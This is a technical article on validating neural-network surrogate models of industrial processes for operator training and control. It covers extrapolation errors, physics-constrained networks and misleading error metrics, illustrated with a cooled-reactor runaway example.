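# Validating neural network surrogate models of industrial processes for operator training and control

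## What surrogate models are, and what training and control ask of them

A surrogate model is a fast learned model that imitates a slower simulation or a plant. In the chemical and refining industries, the slower simulation is usually a first-principles model, which engineers build from physical and chemical laws such as mass and energy balances. Such a model may take seconds or hours to produce one result. A neural network trained to reproduce its results takes almost no time, which makes new uses possible, including two that affect safety. In an operator training simulator, a process model drives a replica control room where operators practise. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller uses a process model to choose the best next moves within limits.

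Surrogates are fast, but they are based only on their training data, whereas mass and energy balances still hold in conditions that nobody has tried. Anyone who wants to rely on a surrogate therefore needs evidence that it is accurate enough, and the amount of evidence needed depends on the consequences of a wrong answer.

### Making a surrogate

Building a surrogate model starts with choosing its inputs, its outputs and the range of each input. Testing every combination of input values is impractical. In *Development of a surrogate model of an amine scrubbing digital twin*, Galeazzi, Prifti and colleagues (2023) calculated that ten inputs at ten levels each would give ten billion cases, which would take about 317 years to compute at one second per case. They instead used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into as many slices as there are samples and puts exactly one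 sample in each slice, so a few thousand points spread over the whole input space.

The simulator modelled a unit at an Italian used-oil refinery that uses an amine solution to remove hydrogen sulphide from gas. Each run took one to ten seconds. The researchers split the unit into two sections and planned 6,000 runs for each, but little more than a third of the runs converged, meaning that the simulator found a solution. Even simulated data can therefore be concentrated around normal operation. For the absorbers, about 97% of runs close to normal operation converged, compared with fewer than 8% in the two wider ranges.

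In the last step, fitting, an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters (in a network, its weights) until the outputs match the simulator's as closely as possible on the training data. A test then measures the model's error on data held out from training. Galeazzi and colleagues fitted mostly random forests, which average many decision trees, and left out deep neural networks because a slow simulator cannot produce enough data to train them. By contrast, Bubel, Seidel and Bortz (2025), in *Reusable Surrogate Models for Distillation Columns*, trained a neural network on more than a million simulated cases.

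Bubel and colleagues also explain that engineers build surrogates because a rigorous column model is a large system of equations that a computer must solve afresh for every case, sometimes without success. A network computes its answer in one pass and never fails to converge. However, the user at least gets a warning when a simulator fails to converge, whereas a network returns a number even for an input that makes no sense. Bubel and colleagues add that most surrogates are specialised prototypes that go out of date as soon as the equipment, operating conditions or chemicals change.

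Surrogates can be trained on plant records instead of simulator output, or the two can be combined. Severinsen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Twins in Operation*, wanted a training simulator for a geothermal power plant in New Zealand. They reduced two years of records to a million steady-state points and fitted a simple model of a heat exchanger to them. They then ran that model at 10,000 sampled conditions, with flows from zero to about 150% of normal, and trained surrogates on the results. They used simulated data because, they note, plant data usually cover a very limited range.

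### A running example: the cooled reactor

A stirred tank receives a steady feed of a chemical A, which reacts and gives off heat, and a jacket of coolant carries the heat away. *Exothermic Continuous Stirred Tank Reactor*, a university teaching notebook that takes its figures from a standard textbook, describes the tank with a mass balance and an energy balance:

$$\dot{c} = \frac{c_f - c}{\tau} - k(T)\,c$$

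$$\dot{T} = \frac{T_f - T}{\tau} + \beta\,k(T)\,c - \alpha\,(T - T_c)$$

Here $c$ is the concentration of A in the tank, $T$ is the tank's temperature, $T_c$ is the coolant's temperature, and a dot marks a rate of change. The feed enters at concentration $c_f$ and temperature $T_f$ and spends an average time $\tau$ in the tank, here one minute. The second term of the energy balance is the heat of reaction, where $\beta$ is the temperature rise for each mole per litre of A consumed, about 209 K. The third term is the heat that crosses the jacket wall, and $\alpha$ is proportional to how well the wall transfers heat. The rate constant is $k(T) = k_0 e^{-E_a/RT}$, with $E_a/R$ about 8,750 K. A surrogate of this reactor would take the current concentration, tank temperature and coolant temperature, and predict the concentration and tank temperature a moment later. A laptop can solve the two equations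 immediately, so this reactor doesn't need a surrogate, but anyone can check a surrogate's predictions against the correct answer.

The hazard is thermal runaway, in which the reaction makes heat faster than the tank can lose it, so the temperature rises and the reaction speeds up further. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*, a leaflet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives the rule of thumb that a reaction's rate doubles with every 10 °C rise. In the notebook's figures, the rate constant also doubles between 350 and 360 K, but with coolant at 300 K the jacket removes only a fifth more heat.

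An extended version of *Exothermic Continuous Stirred Tank Reactor* shows how abrupt the change is. As the coolant warms, the tank settles at no more than about 335 K until the coolant reaches roughly 303.5 K, when the steady state jumps to 375 K or more. Start-up is similarly sensitive. With coolant at 290 K and a tank full of unreacted feed, a start at 341 K is safe, but one at 342 K runs away. A surrogate with an average error of one kelvin would seem very accurate but could still predict a safe start-up when the reactor would run away, or the reverse.

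Real runaways are often worse than a jump to a hot steady state, because the pressure bursts the vessel. A runaway reaction at T2 Laboratories in Florida killed four people and injured 32 in 2007, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's report, *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009). The likely cause was a loss of sufficient cooling, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' summary of the board's finding.

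### Two gaps between the surrogate and the plant

A surrogate that copies a simulator stands two steps away from the plant. For any output, say the reactor temperature,

$$|\text{surrogate} - \text{plant}| \;\le\; |\text{surrogate} - \text{simulator}| + |\text{simulator} - \text{plant}|.$$

More training data and a bigger network can shrink the first term on the right but not the second. The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) lists the two separately among its sources of uncertainty, with "model discrepancy" for the difference between simulator and reality and another entry for the limited number of simulator runs.

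Suppose that deposits on the reactor's jacket wall have cut the real plant's heat transfer by 10%, but the simulator still uses the clean value. With the lower value, the two balances put the threshold for the jump at a coolant temperature just under 300 K, down from about 303 K. If an operator sets the coolant to 301 K, the simulator and any perfect surrogate of it predict a tank temperature of about 326 K. The fouled plant's only remaining steady state is near 383 K, about 57 K hotter than predicted, even though the surrogate matches the simulator exactly.

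Both gaps appear in the refinery study. Galeazzi and colleagues found that, for the gas leaving one absorber, the surrogate's flow rate differed from the simulator's by 0.34% on average, while the simulator's differed from the plant's by about 1%. Over all the measured flows the simulator was about 4% off, which they judged good enough, but it was more than 12% off for one stream of amine solution. They checked the simulator against the plant only on steady-state flow rates. The surrogate also predicts how much hydrogen sulphide, which the unit is meant to remove, remains in the gas. For the same gas stream, this prediction differed from the simulator's by about 13%, but they had no comparable figure for the difference between the simulator and the plant.

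Most neural surrogates come with evidence about the first gap only. Haddad, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *Verification of Neural Network Surrogates*, used networks to design a small reactor. With their largest network, the key design figure came within 0.05% of the optimum given by the equations that the network replaced. The comparison did not involve a physical reactor.

A surrogate fitted directly to plant records has only one gap to validate, the one between itself and the plant. This is an advantage under the conditions the records cover, but they seldom cover upsets. Controllers and safety systems hold a plant near its normal conditions, so the better they work, the less the records vary. Nobody will push a reactor into runaway to collect data. Cleaning removes still more of the variation. Reducing a data set to steady states, as with the million points from New Zealand, deliberately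 removes the transients. The National Research Council holds that validation gives direct information about accuracy only under the conditions that the physical observations cover, and it lists rare events missing from the data as an open research problem.

Verification is checking that a model meets its specification, and validation is checking that it represents reality well enough for its use. If the specification is to reproduce the simulator to within 1 K, then comparing the surrogate with the simulator is verification, and only a comparison with the plant is validation. Machine-learning papers often use the words differently. *A Simulation-Driven Digital Workflow Integrating Bayesian Optimization for Early-Stage Process Design* (2026), for example, reports a "validation" that compares its surrogates with the simulator, both inside and outside their training range. *Verification and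 Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) warns against confusing validation with cross-validation, which estimates a model's accuracy on data like its training data but does not show whether the model is acceptable for its purpose.

### The plant's layers of protection

How much harm a bad prediction can do depends on the plant's other protections against accidents. The first is basic control, which holds temperatures, pressures, flows and levels at their set points. In the example, it adjusts the coolant. Optimizing control, often MPC, sits above basic control and moves the set points toward more profitable operation, but it is not itself a protection. In the example, it would tend to raise the temperature, because the reactor converts most of its feed only when hot.

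If the temperature leaves its normal range, an alarm alerts the operator. HSE's *Control systems*, the regulator's guidance for major-hazard sites, assumes that an operator typically fails to take the correct action one time in ten, and at best one time in a hundred. If the temperature passes the safe limit, separate equipment called a safety instrumented system brings the plant to a safe state, for instance by shutting off the feed. The last protection is relief devices, which are valves or discs that open under excess pressure.

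The risk reductions from protection layers multiply only if the layers are independent. According to Chemical Processing's *Designing Instrumentation and Control for Process Safety*, five layers that each cut the risk tenfold reduce accidents from one a year to one in 100,000 years, but if most of the layers are inside one control system, the total reduction is only a hundredfold. A layer also doesn't count if it is switched off or was designed for a different event. AIChE's *Keep Critical Safeguards Functional* describes an accident at a plant where the pressure control was in manual, the interlock was bypassed and the relief valves were disabled. In 2024, a runaway reaction killed two workers at a food-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky. The relief system worked as built but "was not designed to release pressure from a reaction like this", as the safety board's chairman put it in Insurance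 Journal's *Kentucky Food-Color Plant Was ‘Catastrophe Waiting to Happen,’ CSB Says* (2026).

A surrogate can weaken this independence even when the hardware stays the same. If the simulator that assumes a clean jacket is used to build the controller's model, train the operators and calculate the trip setting, one wrong heat-transfer value affects all three layers.

### Four uses, by the harm a wrong answer can do

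| Use of the surrogate | What a wrong answer does in the example | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Training operators | Trainees learn that 301 K of coolant is safe | Procedures and colleagues, the safety instrumented system, relief |
| Advising operators | The screen recommends 301 K to the operator on shift | The operator's judgement, the safety instrumented system, relief |
| Controlling the plant beneath an independent safety system | The controller sets 301 K itself | Alarms and operators, the safety instrumented system, relief |
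| Performing the safety function | The trip comes too late or never | Relief |

Errors in a training surrogate cause harm later. No real valve moves during practice, but every operator who trained on the same simulator carries the same mistake into a real upset. The surrogate must also be accurate for rare events, where accuracy is hardest to achieve, because those are the events operators most need to practise.

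In control, often nobody reads a surrogate's output before it takes effect, which is why Severinsen and colleagues expect more serious consequences from a surrogate in live operation. The surrogate also runs in a closed loop, where its output changes the plant and therefore its own next input. An independent safety system limits the damage, but HSE points out that failures of ordinary control can increase the demands on that system. HSE guidance treats a system as "low demand" only up to about one demand a year. A trip that fails once in a hundred demands would fail about once a century with one demand a year, but about once in eight years with one a month.

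Unlike the first three uses, the fourth makes the surrogate part of the last automatic barrier. Standards require this barrier to meet one of four grades of reliability, called safety integrity levels (SILs).

Engineers who write standards for models already match the evidence to the consequences of error. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *VVUQ Intro Module* (2025) includes the question of what follows if a simulation result is inaccurate. Assurance is the work of giving people justified confidence about that risk. It usually produces an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Certification is narrower. It is a formal decision by an authority or accredited body that a product meets a named standard. Test bodies certify sensors and logic units to a safety integrity level (SIL), but the UK's Health and Safety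 Executive still requires the plant to confirm that the complete safety function reaches the level it needs. If a safety trip contained a certified neural network, the plant would still have to check the whole trip, from the sensor to the valve.

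## Theory: why networks go wrong outside their data, and what physical constraints can fix

Many surrogate networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. The network's output is therefore a surface made of flat pieces joined at creases. Training arranges the creases so that the surface follows the data, and with enough creases it can fit almost any curve. Beyond the data there is nothing to fit, so the surface soon stops bending and continues at a constant slope.

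In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the slope of a network's output approaches a constant along any straight line outward from the origin (the point where all the scaled inputs are zero). The difference from that constant shrinks in inverse proportion to distance. The proof covers an idealised two-layer network with infinitely many units, trained on squared error in infinitely small steps. Real networks are finite and often deeper, so Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks of various sizes on curved functions and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the data. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation, and the predictions became straight almost as soon as they left the data.

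A network that extrapolates in straight lines can extrapolate a linear relationship correctly, but only if its training data extend in every direction from the origin. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant in training, or restricted some inputs to one sign, networks extrapolated even linear functions badly. Plant records often have this fault, because controllers hold some variables constant and move others together. Changing the type of unit doesn't remove the problem, since networks of tanh units, whose output levels off at both ends, extrapolated a tanh function well but not other functions.

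### The reactor beyond 360 K

In the cooled reactor, the rate constant follows $e^{-8750/T}$, which curves strongly with temperature. Suppose the training data stop at 360 K and the surrogate continues in a straight line from there, with the true curve's slope at that point. With the rate at 350 K set to 1, the true and extrapolated values compare as follows.

| Temperature | True rate | Straight continuation | Shortfall |
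|---|---|---|---|
| 360 K | 2.0 | 2.0 | none |
| 370 K | 3.9 | 3.4 | 13% |
| 380 K | 7.2 | 4.7 | 35% |
| 400 K | 22.8 | 7.4 | 67% |

At a given concentration, the heat release is proportional to the reaction rate, so the surrogate underpredicts it by about 35% at 380 K. The error in the rate of warming is larger because that rate depends on the difference between heat release and heat loss. With half the feed's concentration of A still in the tank and coolant at 300 K, the energy balance gives a true rise of about 555 K per minute at 380 K, while the surrogate gives about 295 K per minute. Operators who practised on the surrogate would therefore expect nearly twice as much time as they have.

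The table is also based on a favorable assumption, that the network's final slope equals the slope at the edge of the data. The theorem does not require this. The true curve steepens throughout, so any average slope over the data is shallower than the slope at the edge. A network that continued with the average slope between 350 and 360 K would predict 44% below the true value at 380 K.

### Other routes to error

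Some physical changes begin only outside the range of the training data. If the reactor's liquid boils at 370 K, a surrogate trained up to 360 K has no example of vapour. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about as much heat as warming 540 kilograms by one degree, so boiling can halt a temperature rise, and in a closed vessel the vapour raises the pressure. Smooth extrapolation from the liquid data would miss both effects. It would also miss a second reaction that starts only at a higher temperature.

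A surrogate can also be wrong inside the range of its data, even when its average error is low. The gain is the change in an output per unit change in an input, and a predictive controller uses gains to choose its moves. A network trained on plant records can easily learn a gain with the wrong sign, an error engineers call gain inversion. In the reactor, operators cool the jacket when the tank runs hot, so cold coolant and a hot tank appear together in the records, and a network fitted to them may predict that colder coolant heats the tank. A controller using that model would respond to a high temperature by warming the coolant.

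A network can predict outputs accurately and still get the gains wrong. Golder, Roy and Hasan (2025), in *DAE-HardNet*, trained a plain network to find the two solutions of a quadratic equation from its coefficients. They scored it with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The network's R² was above 0.998 for both outputs but −4.1 for one of the four gains.

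Errors also build up when a surrogate's prediction becomes its next input. With coolant at 300 K, the reactor has an unstable balance point at 350 K. Near it, the two balances make any small deviation grow by about 10% every two seconds. If a surrogate predicts two seconds ahead and errs by 0.01 K in the same direction each time, the error after a minute would be 0.3 K without this growth, but is about 2 K with it. That is more than the one kelvin that separates a safe start-up from a runaway. A controller still has to predict many steps ahead, but fresh measurements correct its starting point, whereas a training simulator has no plant to correct it. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* (Chen, Constante Flores and Li, 2024) points out that errors can also spread between units. If each unit of a plant has its own surrogate, one surrogate's small violation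 of the mass balance becomes the next one's input.

Optimization makes surrogate errors more harmful because it tends to select settings where the surrogate overestimates performance. Suppose that 100 settings are equally profitable and that a surrogate's errors in profit are random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%. The setting that looks best will look about 2.5% better than it is. This bias is greater outside the data, where errors are larger. Mohammadi, Budman and Pulsipher (2026), in *PL-KKT-hPINN*, warn that an optimizer may search poorly sampled regions for this reason among others, so low training error does not guarantee a feasible optimum. In the reactor, higher temperatures are more profitable, but above 360 K the surrogate also underestimates the heat that the jacket must remove. The optimizer would therefore tend to select dangerous settings that the surrogate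 predicts are safe.

One response is to use an out-of-domain detector to prevent the surrogate from being used outside its training data. The other is to build in knowledge that the data lack. Engineers have done this by limiting gains, keeping part of the first-principles model, and forcing predictions to satisfy balances.

### Limiting the gains

Hartman (2000), in *Training Feedforward Neural Networks with Gain Constraints*, penalized gains that fell outside set limits during training. This method can check gains only at sampled points. Turner and Guiver, in *The State Space Bounded Derivative Network*, objected that these points are an extremely small part of the input space, so meeting the limits there does not guarantee that the network meets them elsewhere.

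Their objection matters most for predictive control. Past data tend to cover only a narrow range of input combinations, because the inputs moved together. A controller planning a change moves one input and holds the others, which immediately takes the process outside that range. Turner and Guiver therefore held that a control model has to extrapolate. They also pointed out that a gain of zero, which tanh networks approach wherever their units level off, is as harmful as a wrong sign, because a controller that divides by the gain to find its next move would calculate an infinite one.

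Their bounded-derivative network builds the limits into the formula. An ordinary tanh network has a bounded output. If a model is the integral of such a network, then its slope is the bounded quantity. With one input $x$, a simple case is

$$y = a\,x + b\,\log\cosh x, \qquad \frac{dy}{dx} = a + b\tanh x .$$

Since $\tanh x$ lies between −1 and 1, the gain lies between $a-|b|$ and $a+|b|$. In the example that Turner and Guiver plot, $a$ is 1.1 and $b$ is 1, so the gain stays between 0.1 and 2.1 and can never change sign. With many inputs, the limits are sums of weights, and the training procedure keeps them within the range the engineer has set. This guarantees the gain limits for every possible input, without sampling. A patent, *Method and apparatus for training a system model with gain constraints*, also relies on the model's structure. Its model adds a linear part to a nonlinear function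 that has at most one bend for each input.

On data from a polypropylene plant, the bounded-derivative network explained 93% of the variation in melt flow index, a measure of how easily the molten plastic flows. Its gain with respect to hydrogen fell smoothly toward a fixed limit, where an ordinary network's gain would have had peaks and troughs. Turner and Guiver worked for AspenTech, which sold a controller based on the method. They did not report a side-by-side trial against a well-trained ordinary network, though their mathematical argument does not depend on one. They reported more than 30 applications in polymer production, where a controller has to move the plant between product grades. An industry paper on the same technology, *An Essential Evolution in Nonlinear Polymer Production Control*, calls grade changes the most dangerous procedures on a polymer plant after start-up and shutdown.

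A gain can stay within its limits and still be wrong. The bounded-derivative network also becomes linear outside its data, so it would make much the same error on the reactor at 380 K. The limits could even enforce the error, because the true slope of the rate curve at 380 K is more than three times the slope at 360 K, and an upper limit taken from the training data would rule out the right answer. Some real gains also change sign. When a reversible reaction gives off heat, warming the reactor first raises the conversion, because the reaction speeds up, and then lowers it, because the equilibrium shifts back toward the reactants. A model whose predicted conversion must always rise with temperature cannot represent the fall.

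### Hybrid models

A hybrid model keeps the equations engineers trust and uses a network only for the parts that are unknown. *ENFORCE* (Lastrucci and Schweidtmann, 2025) describes the serial form, in which a network predicts an unknown quantity and passes it to a first-principles model. In the reactor, the network would predict the rate constant $k(T)$, and the mass and energy balances would use it to calculate the reactor's behavior. In the parallel form, the first-principles model makes a complete prediction and the network adds a correction.

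Hybrids extrapolate better only if the network's part of the problem is easy to extrapolate. A ReLU network that predicts $k$ from $T$ still falls 35% short at 380 K, now inside a set of correct balances. But the logarithm of $k$ is exactly linear in $1/T$:

$$\ln k = \ln k_0 - 8750\,\frac{1}{T}.$$

If the network receives $1/T$ and predicts $\ln k$, the true relationship is a straight line, so the network's linear extrapolation follows it and the prediction at 380 K is 7.2. More generally, Xu and colleagues argue that a network can extrapolate a nonlinear task when its designers build the right nonlinearity into its structure or inputs, so that it only has to learn a linear part. They proved this for a simplified case and supported it with experiments. In one, they predicted the motion of bodies under gravity using graph networks, which apply the same small network to every pair of connected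 objects.

The improvement depends on choosing the right form for the rate equation. If a second reaction with a higher activation energy takes over at 370 K, the plot of $\ln k$ against $1/T$ bends upward, and the hybrid model underpredicts the heat release just as the plain network did. The hybrid model replaces a general assumption of linearity with a specific assumption about the chemistry, which a chemist can at least check in a laboratory.

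### Forcing the balances to hold

An ordinary network does not conserve mass. The simplest remedy, called a physics-informed neural network (PINN), adds a penalty to the training error whenever a prediction breaks a known equation. The penalty reduces violations but does not eliminate them, and training has to balance accuracy against the remaining violations. Chen and colleagues tested their PINN on a simulated plant that makes two ethers. Its error was about four times that of an ordinary network, and its mass balance was hardly better.

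They proposed correcting each prediction instead. Suppose the balances are linear, $A x + B y = b$, where $x$ holds the inputs and $y$ the outputs. The network first makes a raw prediction $\hat y$. A fixed final layer then replaces it with the nearest point that satisfies the balances:

$$\tilde y = \hat y - B^{T}(BB^{T})^{-1}\,(A x + B\hat y - b).$$

The last bracket is how far the raw prediction is from satisfying each balance, and the matrices in front of it spread the correction over the outputs. The formula comes from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard conditions for a constrained optimum, so Chen and colleagues called the method KKT-hPINN, with "h" for hard constraints.

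One of their cases is a reactor that combines benzene and ethylene, one molecule of each, into ethylbenzene. Suppose that 100 units of each reactant enter and the raw prediction is 62 units of ethylbenzene, 41 of benzene and 40 of ethylene. The balances require the leftover amounts of benzene and ethylene to be equal, and benzene and ethylbenzene to total 100. The nearest values that meet both requirements are 60.3 units of ethylbenzene and 39.7 of each reactant.

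In this case the plain network violated the balances by about 0.1 in scaled units and KKT-hPINN by about $10^{-7}$, which is rounding error. KKT-hPINN's average error on new data was also lower, by about a quarter for the ether plant and by 18% for a pair of distillation columns. Chen and colleagues got almost none of this gain when they applied the projection only after training, so it seems to help mainly by steering the training toward plausible answers.

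Heat balances are harder to enforce, because the heat a stream carries is its flow multiplied by a nonlinear function of its temperature, and the surrogate predicts both. In *Picard-KKT-hPINN*, Lastrucci, Gromotka and colleagues (2025) treated the predicted temperature as correct, which makes the balance linear in the flows, and then projected the flows onto it. For a simulated methanol reactor, this cut the mass and heat imbalances to below 0.001%. With 20,000 training cases, the average error was 0.71%, against 0.81% for a plain network. With only 35% of the data, R² was about 0.75, while the plain network's was negative. The drawback is that any error in the predicted temperature carries over into the corrected flows.

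A more general approach replaces the curved constraint with a flat approximation near the raw prediction, projects onto that, and repeats until the violation is small enough. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann proved that this converges if the raw prediction starts close enough to a valid answer; otherwise, a violation may remain. Raw predictions are likely to be furthest off outside the training data, so the guarantee is least likely to apply there, where users most need it. Mohammadi and colleagues avoided the repetition by preparing flat approximations in advance for up to 30 regions of the input space. On a simulated stirred reactor, their method reduced violations by orders of magnitude compared with a plain network, with nearly the same accuracy. Violations were larger when temperature was an input, because the rate constant changes steeply with temperature.

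*Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (Iftakher, Golder and colleagues, 2025) extended projection to limits such as a maximum sulphur content. Golder and colleagues then extended it to differential equations, which a surrogate needs to follow a process through time. In their quadratic example, the constrained network (an earlier version for algebraic equations) scored a perfect 1.0 on every output and every gain. But the two constraints in that example completely determine both outputs, so the projection solved the problem and the network supplied only a starting guess.

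### Exact balances and wrong answers

A surrogate of a real process must have fewer constraints than outputs, or the data would add nothing. The network still determines whatever the constraints leave open. The ethylbenzene reactor has three outputs and two balances, so one quantity, the conversion, remains open. If the true conversion is 75%, the correct outputs are 75, 25 and 25. The corrected prediction of 60.3, 39.7 and 39.7 satisfies both balances but is wrong by nearly 15 units in every output. When the true outputs satisfy the same linear balances, projection never moves a prediction further from them, but it removes only the part of the error that violates a balance.

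The running example shows how much room this leaves. At steady state, the heat from the A that has reacted must equal the heat that leaves with the flow and through the jacket:

$$\frac{T_f - T}{\tau} + \beta\,\frac{c_f - c}{\tau} - \alpha\,(T - T_c) = 0 .$$

The reaction rate does not appear in this equation. With coolant at 305 K, every temperature from about 320 K (no reaction) to about 387 K (complete reaction) satisfies it for some concentration, and only the rate determines which of them the reactor reaches. With the true rate, the only steady state is near 378 K. A surrogate that had learned half the true rate would conserve mass and energy exactly, but it would miss the runaway and predict a stable 324 K, which is 54 K too low.

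Engineers can add the rate law as a further constraint, but a projection layer enforces whatever equation it contains, so the prediction is only as good as the rate law. Iftakher and colleagues demonstrated this with a constraint that deliberately contradicted the data. The data followed $y = x^2$ between 1 and 2, but the constraint required $y \le x$. The network satisfied the constraint almost exactly, and its mean squared error rose from 0.03 to 0.99.

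The same thing can happen by accident. When Iftakher and colleagues modeled a simulated distillation column, a plain network reproduced the simulator with a mean squared error of about $4\times10^{-8}$ but broke the six balances by 0.24 on average. The constrained network met the balances to about $10^{-8}$ but had an error of 0.11. Since the plain network copied the simulator almost perfectly, the simulator's data must also break the balances as the researchers wrote them. When they kept only the four balances that the data satisfied, the constrained network became more accurate than the plain one. A large loss of accuracy after adding a constraint is therefore a warning that the equation and the data disagree.

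That warning fails if the data and the constraints contain the same mistake. Mohammadi and colleagues modelled a reaction in which one molecule of A and two of B form one of C. They required the sum of the three molar concentrations to stay constant, and called this a mass balance. But a reaction conserves mass, not necessarily the number of molecules, and here three molecules become one. Combined with their balances for A and B, the equation gives three times as much C as the reaction can produce. They generated their training and test data from the same equation, so the network fitted the data and met its constraints. Only a comparison with a real reactor or a separately written model could have exposed the error.

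## Tests on data: what error figures show

Developers usually test a surrogate on a random part of the data, often a fifth, that they held out from training. This catches overfitting, in which a model fits its training cases closely but predicts poorly between them. However, a random split gives the training and test data similar distributions, so nearly every test case has close neighbours in the training data. A good score therefore suggests that the surrogate interpolates accurately, but it doesn't show how the surrogate performs in conditions outside the data.

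A test score can overstate a surrogate's accuracy even for interpolation. *A Simulation-Driven Digital Workflow Integrating Bayesian Optimization for Early-Stage Process Design* compares 12 kinds of surrogate for a simulated plant that makes methyl acetate. The surrogates were built from 2,730 simulations in which each of five inputs took one of seven fixed levels. On a random 15% of these, set aside for testing, a medium-sized neural network predicted the plant's energy cost with an R² of 0.97. On 946 new simulations, with inputs drawn at random from the same ranges, its R² was 0.83. XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, fell from 0.97 to 0.46. The scores probably fell because the random split tested the models only at levels that were also in the training data, whereas most of the new cases lay between levels.

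Plant records have a similar weakness. If a historian logs the reactor's temperature every minute, the value at 10:02 is almost the same as the value at 10:01, and a random split will often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. A model that only copied the nearest training record would score well. Training on one year and testing on the next is harder and closer to real use. With simulated data, engineers can hold out whole groups of cases or take the test data from another source, as Bubel and colleagues did for their distillation surrogate. They trained it on mixtures whose properties came partly from a machine-learning prediction, then tested it on 13,494 cases from 420 mixtures with properties from a curated industrial database.

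### Averages and rare large errors

A test usually ends in one or two summary figures, such as the mean absolute error or R². R² compares the mean squared error with the variance of the true values:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the true values}} .$$

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 states of the cooled reactor, with temperatures spread evenly from 300 to 400 K. A surrogate's predictions are off by 0.2 K in all but ten of them. In those ten, it misses a runaway and predicts a temperature 54 K too low. Its mean absolute error is still only 0.25 K and its R² is 0.996, so it looks accurate by both measures.

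R² also depends on how widely the test cases spread. A root-mean-square error of 3 K gives an R² of 0.99 if the true temperatures spread evenly over 100 K. If they spread evenly over only 10 K, the same error gives an R² slightly below zero. Widening the test range can therefore raise R² without making the predictions more accurate.

For the refinery surrogate, Galeazzi and colleagues report an R² of 0.91 for the hydrogen sulphide left in the gas from the high-pressure absorber. The mean percentage error was 51%, and the mean absolute error was about 61 parts per million in a stream that normally contains well under one. The surrogate can distinguish very dirty gas from clean gas, but it cannot show whether the absorber is cleaning the gas to its normal level. Summary figures can also make accurate predictions look poor. For a stream that contains practically no hydrogen, the R² for hydrogen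 was about minus 24 million, although the typical error was about $10^{-32}$.

The average error also depends on which operating conditions the test cases cover. Most of the absorber simulations that converged were close to normal operation, so the overall error mostly reflects the error there. The test excludes conditions in which the simulator failed to converge, and these may well be the hardest to predict.

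It is more useful to report the largest error and the inputs that produced it. Bubel and colleagues left fewer than 20 errors out of a histogram because including them would have stretched the axis. Each was above 0.1 in mole fraction, so a product with a predicted purity of 99% could actually be less than 89% pure. They disclosed the omission, but a user would want to know which mixtures were involved. Random tests can also miss larger errors. An optimizer that searches for inputs where the surrogate and simulator disagree most will usually find one.

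Engineers can also divide the operating envelope into regions, such as normal running, start-up and loss of cooling, and report the error for each. Near a safety limit, the size of the error matters less than whether the surrogate's prediction is on the same side of the limit as the simulator's. For the reactor's start-up, where 341 K is safe but 342 K is not, the most useful figure is the number of runaways that the surrogate predicts to be safe.

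A surrogate that predicts one step at a time also needs a test over long runs, because its errors feed back into its inputs. The engineer starts the surrogate and the simulator from the same state, applies the same valve movements to both, and does not correct the surrogate's predictions during the run. Temperature differences alone can be misleading. When the reactor is heating at 555 K per minute, a delay of two seconds, which no trainee would notice, causes a difference of about 18 K. If the reactor runs away in the simulator but settles in the surrogate, the surrogate has failed, however small the average error. The results should therefore include the timing of each alarm and trip, and the number of runs in which the surrogate and the simulator end in different states.

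### A split by distance: the geothermal preheater

Severinsen and colleagues designed a test harder than a random split. Their surrogate for the geothermal training simulator imitates the plant's preheater, where hot brine warms an organic fluid on its way to the turbine. The six inputs are the inlet temperature, pressure and flow of each stream. The outputs are each stream's outlet temperature, pressure drop and change in enthalpy (heat content).

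Severinsen and colleagues first compared eight methods on a random split of their 10,000 simulated cases. A draft of their conference paper gives R² values from 0.969 for support vector regression to 0.998 for kriging, which predicts from a weighted combination of known points. The neural network scored 0.994. The researchers call these figures a poor measure of performance, and the other error figures in the draft support that judgment. If errors follow a bell curve, the root-mean-square error is about 1.25 times the mean absolute error. Here it was 3.6 times as large for the network and 4.9 times for kriging. Either a few errors were far larger than the rest, or the scores pool outputs of very different sizes. Readers cannot tell which, because the draft gives no units and no separate score for each output.

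For the harder test, the researchers divided the points by distance, trained the models on the nearer four-fifths and tested them on the more distant fifth. They then compared two versions of each model, with identical settings, on the distant points that the random split had also held out. Only one version had been trained on data from the outer region. Extrapolation was less accurate than interpolation, as expected, but in their graph the loss of accuracy was roughly 2% at most. Adding a second layer to the network improved its extrapolation considerably, as did a well-tuned penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation), which favours smoother functions.

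This is a mild form of extrapolation, because the distant points still lie inside the sampled ranges. The graph's distance axis starts at about 0.8, which is where the outermost fifth of the points would begin if each input ran from 0 to 1 and the researchers measured distance from the centre. On that scale, a point with one input at its limit and the others in the middle is 0.5 from the centre, and a point with two inputs at their limits is 0.71 away, so both would be in the training data. The test would then cover unusual combinations of three or more extreme values, but no flow or temperature beyond the range of the training data.

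Severinsen and colleagues write that the result does not show that the model can extrapolate this accurately in general, and that any result is specific to the system. They knew in advance where the fluids change phase, and they warn that the surrogate could be inaccurate if the working fluid began to boil in conditions missing from training. A preheater is also one of the simplest units in a plant, with no reaction that could run away. The surrogate predicts steady states, while trainees need to see how the plant moves between them. The comparison was with the exchanger model, so it does not measure how far that model differs from the plant. The method takes little effort and would work for any surrogate, provided that engineers don't also use the distant points to choose the model's settings. The researchers propose using the points for that purpose too.

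### Tests beyond the training range

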